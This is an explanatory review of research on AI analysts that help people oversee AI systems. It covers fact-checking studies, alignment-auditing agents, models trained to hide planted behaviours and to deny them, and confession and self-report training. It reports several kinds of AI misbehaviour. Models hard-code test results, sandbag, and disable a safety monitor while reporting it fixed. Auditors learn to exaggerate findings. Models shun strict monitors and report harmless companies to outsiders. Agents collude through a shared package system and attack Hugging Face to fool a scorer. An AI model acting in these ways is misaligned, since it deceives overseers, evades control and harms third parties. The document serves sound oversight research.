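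Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

AI agents did nearly all the work for this second analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from another model family check a larger sample. They acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors and that someone independent should audit the results. Readers of *AutoAnalysis* are therefore also relying on AI analysts, though its main finding is more credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis.

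The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. But an "explanation" can be anything from a quotation to a persuasive argument, and these can affect people in opposite ways.

### Showing verdicts or showing evidence

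Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At Google DeepMind, they collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users and had specially trained people establish which were accurate. They then built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

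The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could do their own research, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the vote for these sentences and the fact-checker's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

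Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They showed nine groups of about 70 people different parts of its output and gave a tenth group no help. Some groups saw only search results, some also saw selected quotations, and others saw various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Every display included a warning that the AI could be misleading. The table compares the most successful display with one of the most persuasive. The figure marked "about" follows from the others in its row.

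| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw verdicts with reasoning adopted more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Verdicts shown with only a confidence score also led people to adopt the AI's errors. Of the nine displays, only quotations without a verdict significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

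The table also roughly shows how much people depended on the analyst. Without help, they did 10 points better on sentences the AI judged correctly than on those it misjudged, presumably because the former were easier. The gap grew to 15 points with quotations and to about 41 with reasoning and verdicts. An overseer who sees an analyst's full argument may come to depend less on the original system but heavily on the analyst.

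Whether this is a worthwhile trade-off depends on how often the analyst is right. If the success rates in the table stayed the same for a more accurate fact-checker, quotations alone would do better than the fuller display until the AI was right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, anyone who copied the AI's verdict would do better than both groups, so the fuller display would be the best policy only between those two figures. People might adjust to a better fact-checker, so these thresholds are only a guide.

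In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Those without AI help did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still made errors by following it. Every display of the AI's help also made people slower than they were without help.

A ninth group saw two AI-written cases side by side, one for each verdict. They did no better than people without help, whether the AI was right or wrong. Their display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and they may have ignored it.

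Jain and colleagues had 264 people judge the 280 difficult sentences using search results and quotations. Their combined votes were right on 84.5% of those sentences, which raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%.

The quotations may explain only part of the gain. The comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first round of the study, and many people had gained practice since then. In a later round, people without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Routing the difficult sentences to these practised people produced 90.3% accuracy overall without help and 90.5% with quotations. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result,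 so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

### Help that rarely catches mistakes

Checking facts on the web is a favourable case, because people can look up the same sources as the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried similar methods on 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering expert science, long documents, factual research and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered the questions.

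On the questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. Routing the AI's least confident answers to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added only about 9 points. The AI's confidence was also a poor indicator of which questions those were.

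Xu and colleagues then gave people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions about which the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, which is lower by less than one question.

People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, but only the first increase was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the overall improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. People tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. Under the stricter definition used here, it is a milder failure, because the suggestions did not make people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. But the suggestions did little to help people notice the AI's mistakes, which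 is the help an overseer most needs.

In another version, the AI broke each question into an average of about nine smaller tasks and sent people the ones it was unsure about. It then assembled the results into an answer. This seemed to help with factual research and long documents, although the study used few questions from each test.

It did not improve results on any of the three tests of deception. In one, people had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. GPT-5-mini divided the conversations by subject, producing tasks about gardening advice, for example, but none about whether the AI was being deceptive. The manager could have the same problem if her analyst split its review into questions about refunds, invoices and tax but included none about whether the coding agent had altered the tests. She would never learn about the tampering, however well she answered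 the questions. She can avoid this by writing the most important questions herself.

Without help, people scored 83.3% on that test, about the same as the AI's 81.7%. They were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. This suggests that people could add something useful, but the AI's confidence didn't help in deciding when to ask them. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

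### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

In these experiments, the AI analyst either examined someone else's work or answered a test question. Recchia and colleagues studied people who had to judge an AI's answers with that same AI's help, which makes it harder to reduce dependence on the AI's self-reports.

In their first experiment, people who questioned a model that was right 75% of the time raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but answered wrongly on about 100 of the 576 it got right.

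Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out how people had avoided the model's errors. In 40 of them, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from those replies, or both. In 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. People could not rely on either against a system that gave the same false account every time.

The second experiment used 106 freelancers who had done well in a trial task. Each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also received six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

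The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. GPT-4's answers contained many claims, and a wrong answer could include several true ones. A person who confirmed one of those might trust the wrong conclusion more. The later participants showed the same pattern, even though they earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right.

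GPT-4's suggested questions did not help either. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not and 75% for GPT-4 itself. For each wrong answer, experts thought that at least one of the six questions could help a non-expert find the mistake, but they judged only about 40% of the questions useful, and the rest probably used up time.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others had some of the lowest scores in either group. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held good researchers back, but the result makes that possibility worth testing.

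These findings conflict with Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which people did better than the unreliable assistant they questioned. Anthropic encouraged participants to ask for quotations and check them, to request arguments for each answer, and to reset the conversation often because the assistant tended not to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues gave similar advice to the people in their first experiment, but those participants still did worse than the model.

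The reanalysis of the 2022 data offers a partial explanation. People may have answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the others. On these questions, they sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Any advantage gained this way will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

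This pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. The explanation therefore covers only half of the 2022 result. On the stories, people may have contributed in another way, such as by checking the assistant's quotations against the text. In the published version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues also limit their negative conclusions to the simple methods they tested.

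### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The clearest example of a useful analyst comes from work that consists mostly of checking quotations against documents. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds, a court can rule for the company by default. The main court in Los Angeles reviews up to 30,000 requests for these rulings a year, and its attorneys have about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4% of them outright.

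One AI assistant checks whether a case meets seven legal requirements, such as proof of who owns the debt. It gives a verdict on each and quotes the passages it relied on. A program then searches the court file for each quotation and discards any it can't find. This removes invented quotations, but the assistant can still overlook or misread evidence.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. It helped most where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer mistakes when checking the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

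Some students followed wrong recommendations that they would probably have rejected on their own. But students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained far more right answers from it than they lost. The display combined verdicts with reasons, as did the harmful displays in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. It most likely helped here because the assistant was right about 93% of the time, compared with 60.5% in that experiment, so following it led to wrong answers much less often. The quotations also led directly to a page that the student could open. Worledge and colleagues did not test quotations without verdicts, so the students might have done even better with those.

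But accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare. Of the 204 reviews in each group, only 6 involved a case without adequate proof of who owned the debt. Someone who approved every case unread would have been right about this requirement 97% of the time, more than the students with the assistant (93%) or without it (88%). Each group caught only half of these defects. The assistant was more useful for catching companies that asked for more money than their original complaint allowed. Students who had it caught 94% of these 18 cases, compared with 61% for the others.

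### Whether people beat plain deference

The table compares the main results with what people would have achieved by accepting the AI's answer every time. The court figures are averages over the seven requirements.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: difficult sentences, quotations shown | 67.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| Jain and colleagues: the same sentences, practised people, everything shown | 74.1% | 60.5% | 70.0% |
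| Xu and colleagues: two answers suggested | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Recchia and colleagues: conversation | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues: online research | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Worledge and colleagues: court cases | 88% | 93% | 94% |

People clearly beat the AI only on the sentences that Jain and colleagues selected because the AI was unsure of them. The law students' one-point lead was not statistically significant. These results often favour deferring to the analyst if the overseer knows it is better than she is and wants only the highest average accuracy.

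The manager has a reason not to always defer to her analyst. The AIs in these experiments made ordinary mistakes at a rate the researchers had measured, but she doesn't know her analyst's error rate and can't rule out that it favours the coding agent. If she always defers, she will approve anything a biased analyst approves. Using her own judgment may be worth losing a few points of accuracy, but only if she then catches the bias. People in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues lost accuracy this way and still missed more than 60% of the model's errors.

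### Remedies

One common proposal is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice, so they have their own judgment to compare with it. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. But in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people recorded their own estimates first and then moved towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The experiments had no group that skipped this step, so it may have helped a little. A first guess offers little protection to someone who knows almost nothing about the subject. The manager can't form an opinion about 60,000 lines in advance, but she can decide which refund tests the software must pass before she opens the analyst's report.

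Showing evidence without a verdict has better support, at least for people new to a task. It keeps the part of the analyst's work that an overseer can check for herself. It may work less well if she can already guess the verdict. Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators can be swayed by what they expect a system to claim, even if they never see the claim. The manager, for example, can guess that the coding agent's summary reports success without reading it. The analyst also chooses which quotations to show, so an overseer who sees only those still depends on its selection.

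Using the AI's confidence to decide which cases to send to people improved most on simply deferring to the AI. The gain equals the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their accuracy advantage over the AI on those cases. In Jain and colleagues' study, people working without help received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, for an overall gain of 1.6 points. The method fails if the AI is as confident when wrong as when right, as Xu and colleagues found on the deception tests.

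Routing also fails to catch the fact-checker's confident mistakes. The fact-checker was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences on which its confidence was high enough to skip human review. These made up about three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best combined system. A biased analyst could exploit this by reporting high confidence to avoid review.

The manager can reduce that risk by also checking a random sample of the confident verdicts. She could expect seven or eight errors in a sample of 100 from those 1,638 sentences. But the people who check the sample need to be more reliable than the usual reviewers, who were less accurate than the AI where it was confident and would often overrule it wrongly. Jain and colleagues used three specially trained fact-checkers for every sentence to establish the right answers. The manager could do the same for 100 verdicts, though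 not for all of them.

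## Analysts that test the system directly

Most of the analysts described so far examine work that the overseen system has already done. An investigating agent can also run the system and watch how it behaves. The manager could give such an investigator a fresh copy of her coding agent. The investigator might create 200 small billing projects, make the refunds impossible to repair in half of them, and count how often the coding agent still reports success on that half. She would then know how reliable its success reports are without having to trust any of them.

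### How an investigator works

An investigating agent is a language model given tools and a broad question, such as whether another model, the target, has a hidden aim. The agent talks to the target, forms a hypothesis about what it tends to do, and invents situations in which that tendency would show. It can also ask the target about itself and compare the answer with the target's behaviour. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent looked at a model's internal activations, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model.

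Anthropic tried its investigator on a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They had trained the model to exploit invented flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to deny doing so. One such flaw was a tendency to give higher scores to answers that mention countries' populations in brackets. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four teams of human researchers uncovered the model's aim without knowing in advance what it was.

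A single investigating agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The agents depended heavily on tools for reading activations and searching the training data, which an overseer who buys access to a finished system usually won't have. Anthropic also used this model while developing the agents, so the figures may be too favourable.

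In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for quickly testing a model in many situations. A researcher describes a situation in plain language. One AI model, the auditor, simulates that situation for the model being tested, including the users and the results of any commands it runs, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Another model, the judge, scores each transcript for problems such as deception and picks out the most worrying ones for a person to read. The first trial covered 14 leading models and 111 situations.

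In some of these situations, models working inside a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers changed one detail at a time. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some still tried to report plainly harmless practices, such as putting sugar in candy. A model might say that it acted to prevent harm, but Anthropic's results suggest that it was partly following a familiar kind of story. An overseer who only asked the model for its reasons could easily have missed this.

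### Models trained not to confess

AuditBench comes closest to directly testing whether an analyst can do without the system's self-reports. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours included constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

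Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before training against confession, models admitted their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts if they had learned it from conversations and 51% if they had learned it from documents. The stronger form of this training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and had an extra tool in some runs. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time, or 35.5% in a later version of the paper. The figures below also come from that later version. The "helper" in the table is another model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at once.

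| What the investigator had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the target continue ordinary text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri's standard situations | 30.9% |
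| A version of the target with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

These success rates are not directly comparable with the admission rates, which are measured per answer. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of containing an admission, 50 questions would produce at least one admission 64% of the time. But the investigator often didn't need an admission, because it could see models flattering users, promoting themselves or trying to form emotional bonds in their ordinary replies.

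The most successful tools got the target to reveal its behaviour when it was not answering as an assistant. For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write a user's message, it often invented a user who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. An overseer could repeat that comparison to check the finding, even though the first clue came from the system itself.

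These tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents. For models that had learned it from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future system with a real secret would resemble.

The scoring is also generous because it counts a success if any of ten guesses is right. A manager with ten suspicions about her coding agent, most of them wrong, would still have to test each one. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

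### Evidence that the investigator fails to use

Some of the tools in AuditBench read the target's activations. Sparse autoencoders break the activations down into features that people can label, such as "AI governance", and activation oracles describe the activations in sentences. Both can help a great deal in particular cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

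Across all the models, though, tools for reading or changing activations did worse than the best conversational tools. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce good evidence when researchers examine its output separately but fail to help the agent that uses it.

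One reason is that agents neglect their tools. The investigator never used plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Another is that a noisy tool can lead the investigator to pursue problems that don't exist. Pushing a target's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which explains the low success rate in the table. An overseer who uses this method can get a self-report less accurate than the original denial.

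The investigator can also have the right evidence and misunderstand it. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It had trouble choosing the right hypothesis from so many possibilities, though it could easily check one once it had it.

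Adding Petri as a second analyst partly replaced the investigators' own work, a problem that resembles over-reliance in people. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and in half of the runs with summaries they used the questions to test hypotheses taken from Petri. They were better at finding a model that deferred to users' mistakes, but worse at finding one that withheld information to protect animals.

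Evidence can also disappear between the analyst and the overseer. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the method Anthropic uses to audit its models before release. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. A researcher who didn't know which was which had two hours with the results of Petri's audit, about 2,100 transcripts, and identified all five correctly.

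Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence got lost when Petri combined thousands of them. The researcher recovered it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor changed it so that it could no longer detect anything, then reported that the monitor was fixed. This is a good reason for the manager to ask an investigator for its ten most worrying transcripts as well as its conclusion.

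### Planted behaviours and real ones

Researchers plant behaviours because they need to know the right answer to score an investigator. But training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, so a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find. The investigator in AuditBench also knew there was something to find, whereas the manager's investigator wouldn't know whether her coding agent had any hidden tendency.

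AuditBench's models were also secretive in only a limited way, since they were trained to deny a behaviour while still showing it. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Anthropic acknowledges that models can often tell from artificial details that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, and the third version has an add-on that runs tests with the target's real instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool isn't run by a company whose models it tests.

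Investigators have done badly against models that hide what they can do. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier exercise by AISI, none of ten detection methods reliably identified models that researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. An investigator can catch a false claim of success by examining the work, but when a model claims it can't do something, a failed attempt looks the same whether the claim is true or false.

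Finding rare behaviour takes many tests. If the coding agent conceals a failed test in 1% of the situations where it could, an investigator needs about 300 suitable runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a rate of 0.1%, the investigator needs about 3,000. The situations also have to contain whatever triggers the behaviour. For example, an investigator could test the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers many times and find nothing unless someone in the conversation appeared to work at Anthropic.

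*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a test on behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers built a tool on top of Petri to reproduce the four steps of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The auditor needed little more than a general description of each step, but some steps took far more attempts than others. The auditor also had an advantage because the incident had already shown what to look for.

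### Auditors that learn to exaggerate

A developer can try to improve an investigator by rewarding it for good investigations, and the choice of reward affects what it reports. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models with hidden behaviours written into their instructions. They began with two simple rewards: Petri's score for how concerning a transcript was, used with ordinary commercial models, and an all-or-nothing reward, used with the models that had hidden behaviours.

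Both rewards backfired, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. The first reward led it to rely on pressing targets for confessions, and the second made it aggressive and manipulative.

An auditor might learn to overclaim if wrong accusations aren't penalised. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it assigns a 30% probability to a target having a certain behaviour. If a correct accusation earns one point and a wrong one loses nothing, an accusation scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong accusation loses one point, the average falls to −0.4, and the auditor scores higher by answering "I don't know".

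Rosu and Wang changed the training so that a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same situation and rewarded the better one. This reward proved harder to exploit. They also made half of the training targets innocent, because including innocent targets was necessary to keep false alarms low. The best auditor learned to run controlled experiments, changing one detail of a situation at a time instead of pushing for a confession.

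| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the audit | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Avoiding false alarms | 99.6 | not given |
| Realism of the situations | 14.0, up from 4.6 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also did better on AuditBench's models, which it had not seen in training. Both auditors scored far lower on realism than on quality, so a target that looks for signs of a test would probably still find them.

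The economists' warning about a checker's terms of employment therefore also applies to AI analysts. The first auditors had no reason to protect their targets, but their reports were still unreliable because of what their training had rewarded. An overseer who relies on such an analyst instead of a system that overstates its success still gets exaggerated reports, now about the problems the analyst claims to have found. The manager should ask whoever supplies her investigator how often it reports problems in sound systems, or test it on a few programs she knows are sound.

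### Training the system to confess

Other researchers have tried to make the self-report itself more honest. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a method that has a model write a confession after its main answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that the confession lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did it, and notes any doubts. During training, a judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce any reward the model got by cheating on the task.

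They expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard programming task passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the judge 50% of the time. A model seeking reward will use the trick. In its confession, it could deny the trick and perhaps fool the judge half the time again. But if showing exactly how the trick worked convinces the judge more often than that, admitting it earns more reward.

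In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, whatever the real count was, and the judge got worse at detecting failures. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

Other results were less complete. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the 2025 work, when a version of GPT-5 misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. If an agent cheats in 20% of its runs, confesses to cheating in half of those and never confesses falsely, 11% of the runs without a confession still involve cheating.

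Training a model to admit factual mistakes can also make it more likely to admit secret goals. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether it was right. They tested this model and the original by giving each a secret goal, such as getting a user's email address, and telling it to keep the goal confidential. The original always denied having such a goal, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and falsely claimed one at most 1% of the time. But the models could read these goals in their instructions, and a tendency acquired in training may be harder for a model to describe.

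A system can also have information about its own conduct that an outside analyst cannot discover. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an "honest persona" for a copy of the model from the experiment by Marks and colleagues. The persona is a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model works and is turned on afterwards to review the answer. None of the persona's training examples contained the invented flaws that the model exploited.

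| Reviewer | Exploitative answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| An outside reviewer, the original Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with its honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The outside reviewer could see only that some answers looked odd, while the persona often named the flaw the model was exploiting. This is the best case for self-reports, because the flaws were invented and no outsider could have known about them.

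### Why each approach needs the other

An admission is easy to check because it tells the overseer where to look, while "I found nothing wrong" gives her no such help. A critic in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that an AI's assurance that its work is fine is as hard to verify as the work. abhishuoza, who reproduced the method with a small model, found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. If the coding agent wrongly believes that "accepted" means the customer has been paid, it won't know there is an error to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it gets but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

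Systems may also be unwilling to report their misbehaviour to strict reviewers. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that could choose which monitors would receive reports of their misbehaviour. The models called stricter human reviewers less often and almost never called the strictest. If the manager lets her coding agent choose who receives reports of its misbehaviour, she may not receive them.

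A model trained to describe its own behaviour can still report behaviours it doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. With it, 50 of AuditBench's 56 models correctly described their planted behaviour at least some of the time. But the adapter has a high false-positive rate and tends to report behaviours from its own training examples. A critique, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, found that suggestive opening words could make it misreport almost every time.

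These reports are more useful to an investigator as leads than as verdicts. Investigators can test a hypothesis well but struggle to think of the right one, and a confession gives them one to test. AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter's help, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The gap may be smaller, since text continuation scored 58.0% in the later AuditBench figures. On the model from the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the adapter reported 16 of 52 known behaviours, while the model alone admitted 2. The adapter never stated the aim behind those behaviours, so an analyst would still have to infer it from the pattern.

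Self-reports and outside monitors also miss different things. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they secretly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the share of runs with successful, undetected misbehaviour from 56% to 6%. Outside monitors of similar ability missed 38% to 46% of the cases that the self-reports caught. The self-reports had the greatest advantage when each action looked normal, such as booking an expensive flight to favour one airline. The monitors did as well or better when a single action was obviously suspicious, and using both worked best.

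Confession training depends on analysts too, because a judge has to decide which confessions to reward. If the judge shares the system's mistakes, it will reward sincere but wrong confessions. An investigator that has run the system in known situations can supply test cases for that judge.

The order in which an investigator sees evidence probably matters, because the AuditBench agents readily adopted Petri's hypotheses. The manager could have some copies of her investigator test the coding agent before they see its confession, and give the others the confession at the start. The first group might find a problem the coding agent left out, while the second checks what it admitted.

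## AI analysts in a real investigation

The manager's investigator can run fresh copies of her coding agent, but the people who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that even its own researchers had no access. The investigators had to rely on the records the agents had left behind, which were far too long for them to read.

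OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program in a specified way and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software. They soon worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according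 to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by three outsiders, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one novel a day.

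The investigators therefore used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol as their analysts, with about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been copies of this model, and nearly all the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, searched some transcripts further, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and some parts of the transcripts, usually ones an analyst had pointed out.

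### Finding out what was missing

One of the analysts' most useful results was a sign that the investigators' evidence was incomplete. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They had an analyst take 100 random messages from the board and look in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then ran a larger test, which indicated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

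The investigators had already asked for broader data, but OpenAI had replied that assembling it would take too long. After these tests, it provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The analysts repeated the test on the third visit and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the new set, so the true share is very probably above 95%. Because some transcripts had gaps, Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had captured a little over 90% of message-board activity.

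The analysts made the investigators less dependent on OpenAI's choice of evidence. OpenAI could repeat the test because anyone with the data can compare a message with the action that posted it. The first analyst's failures to find an author were less reliable than its identifications, since it missed half of the authors that OpenAI later found.

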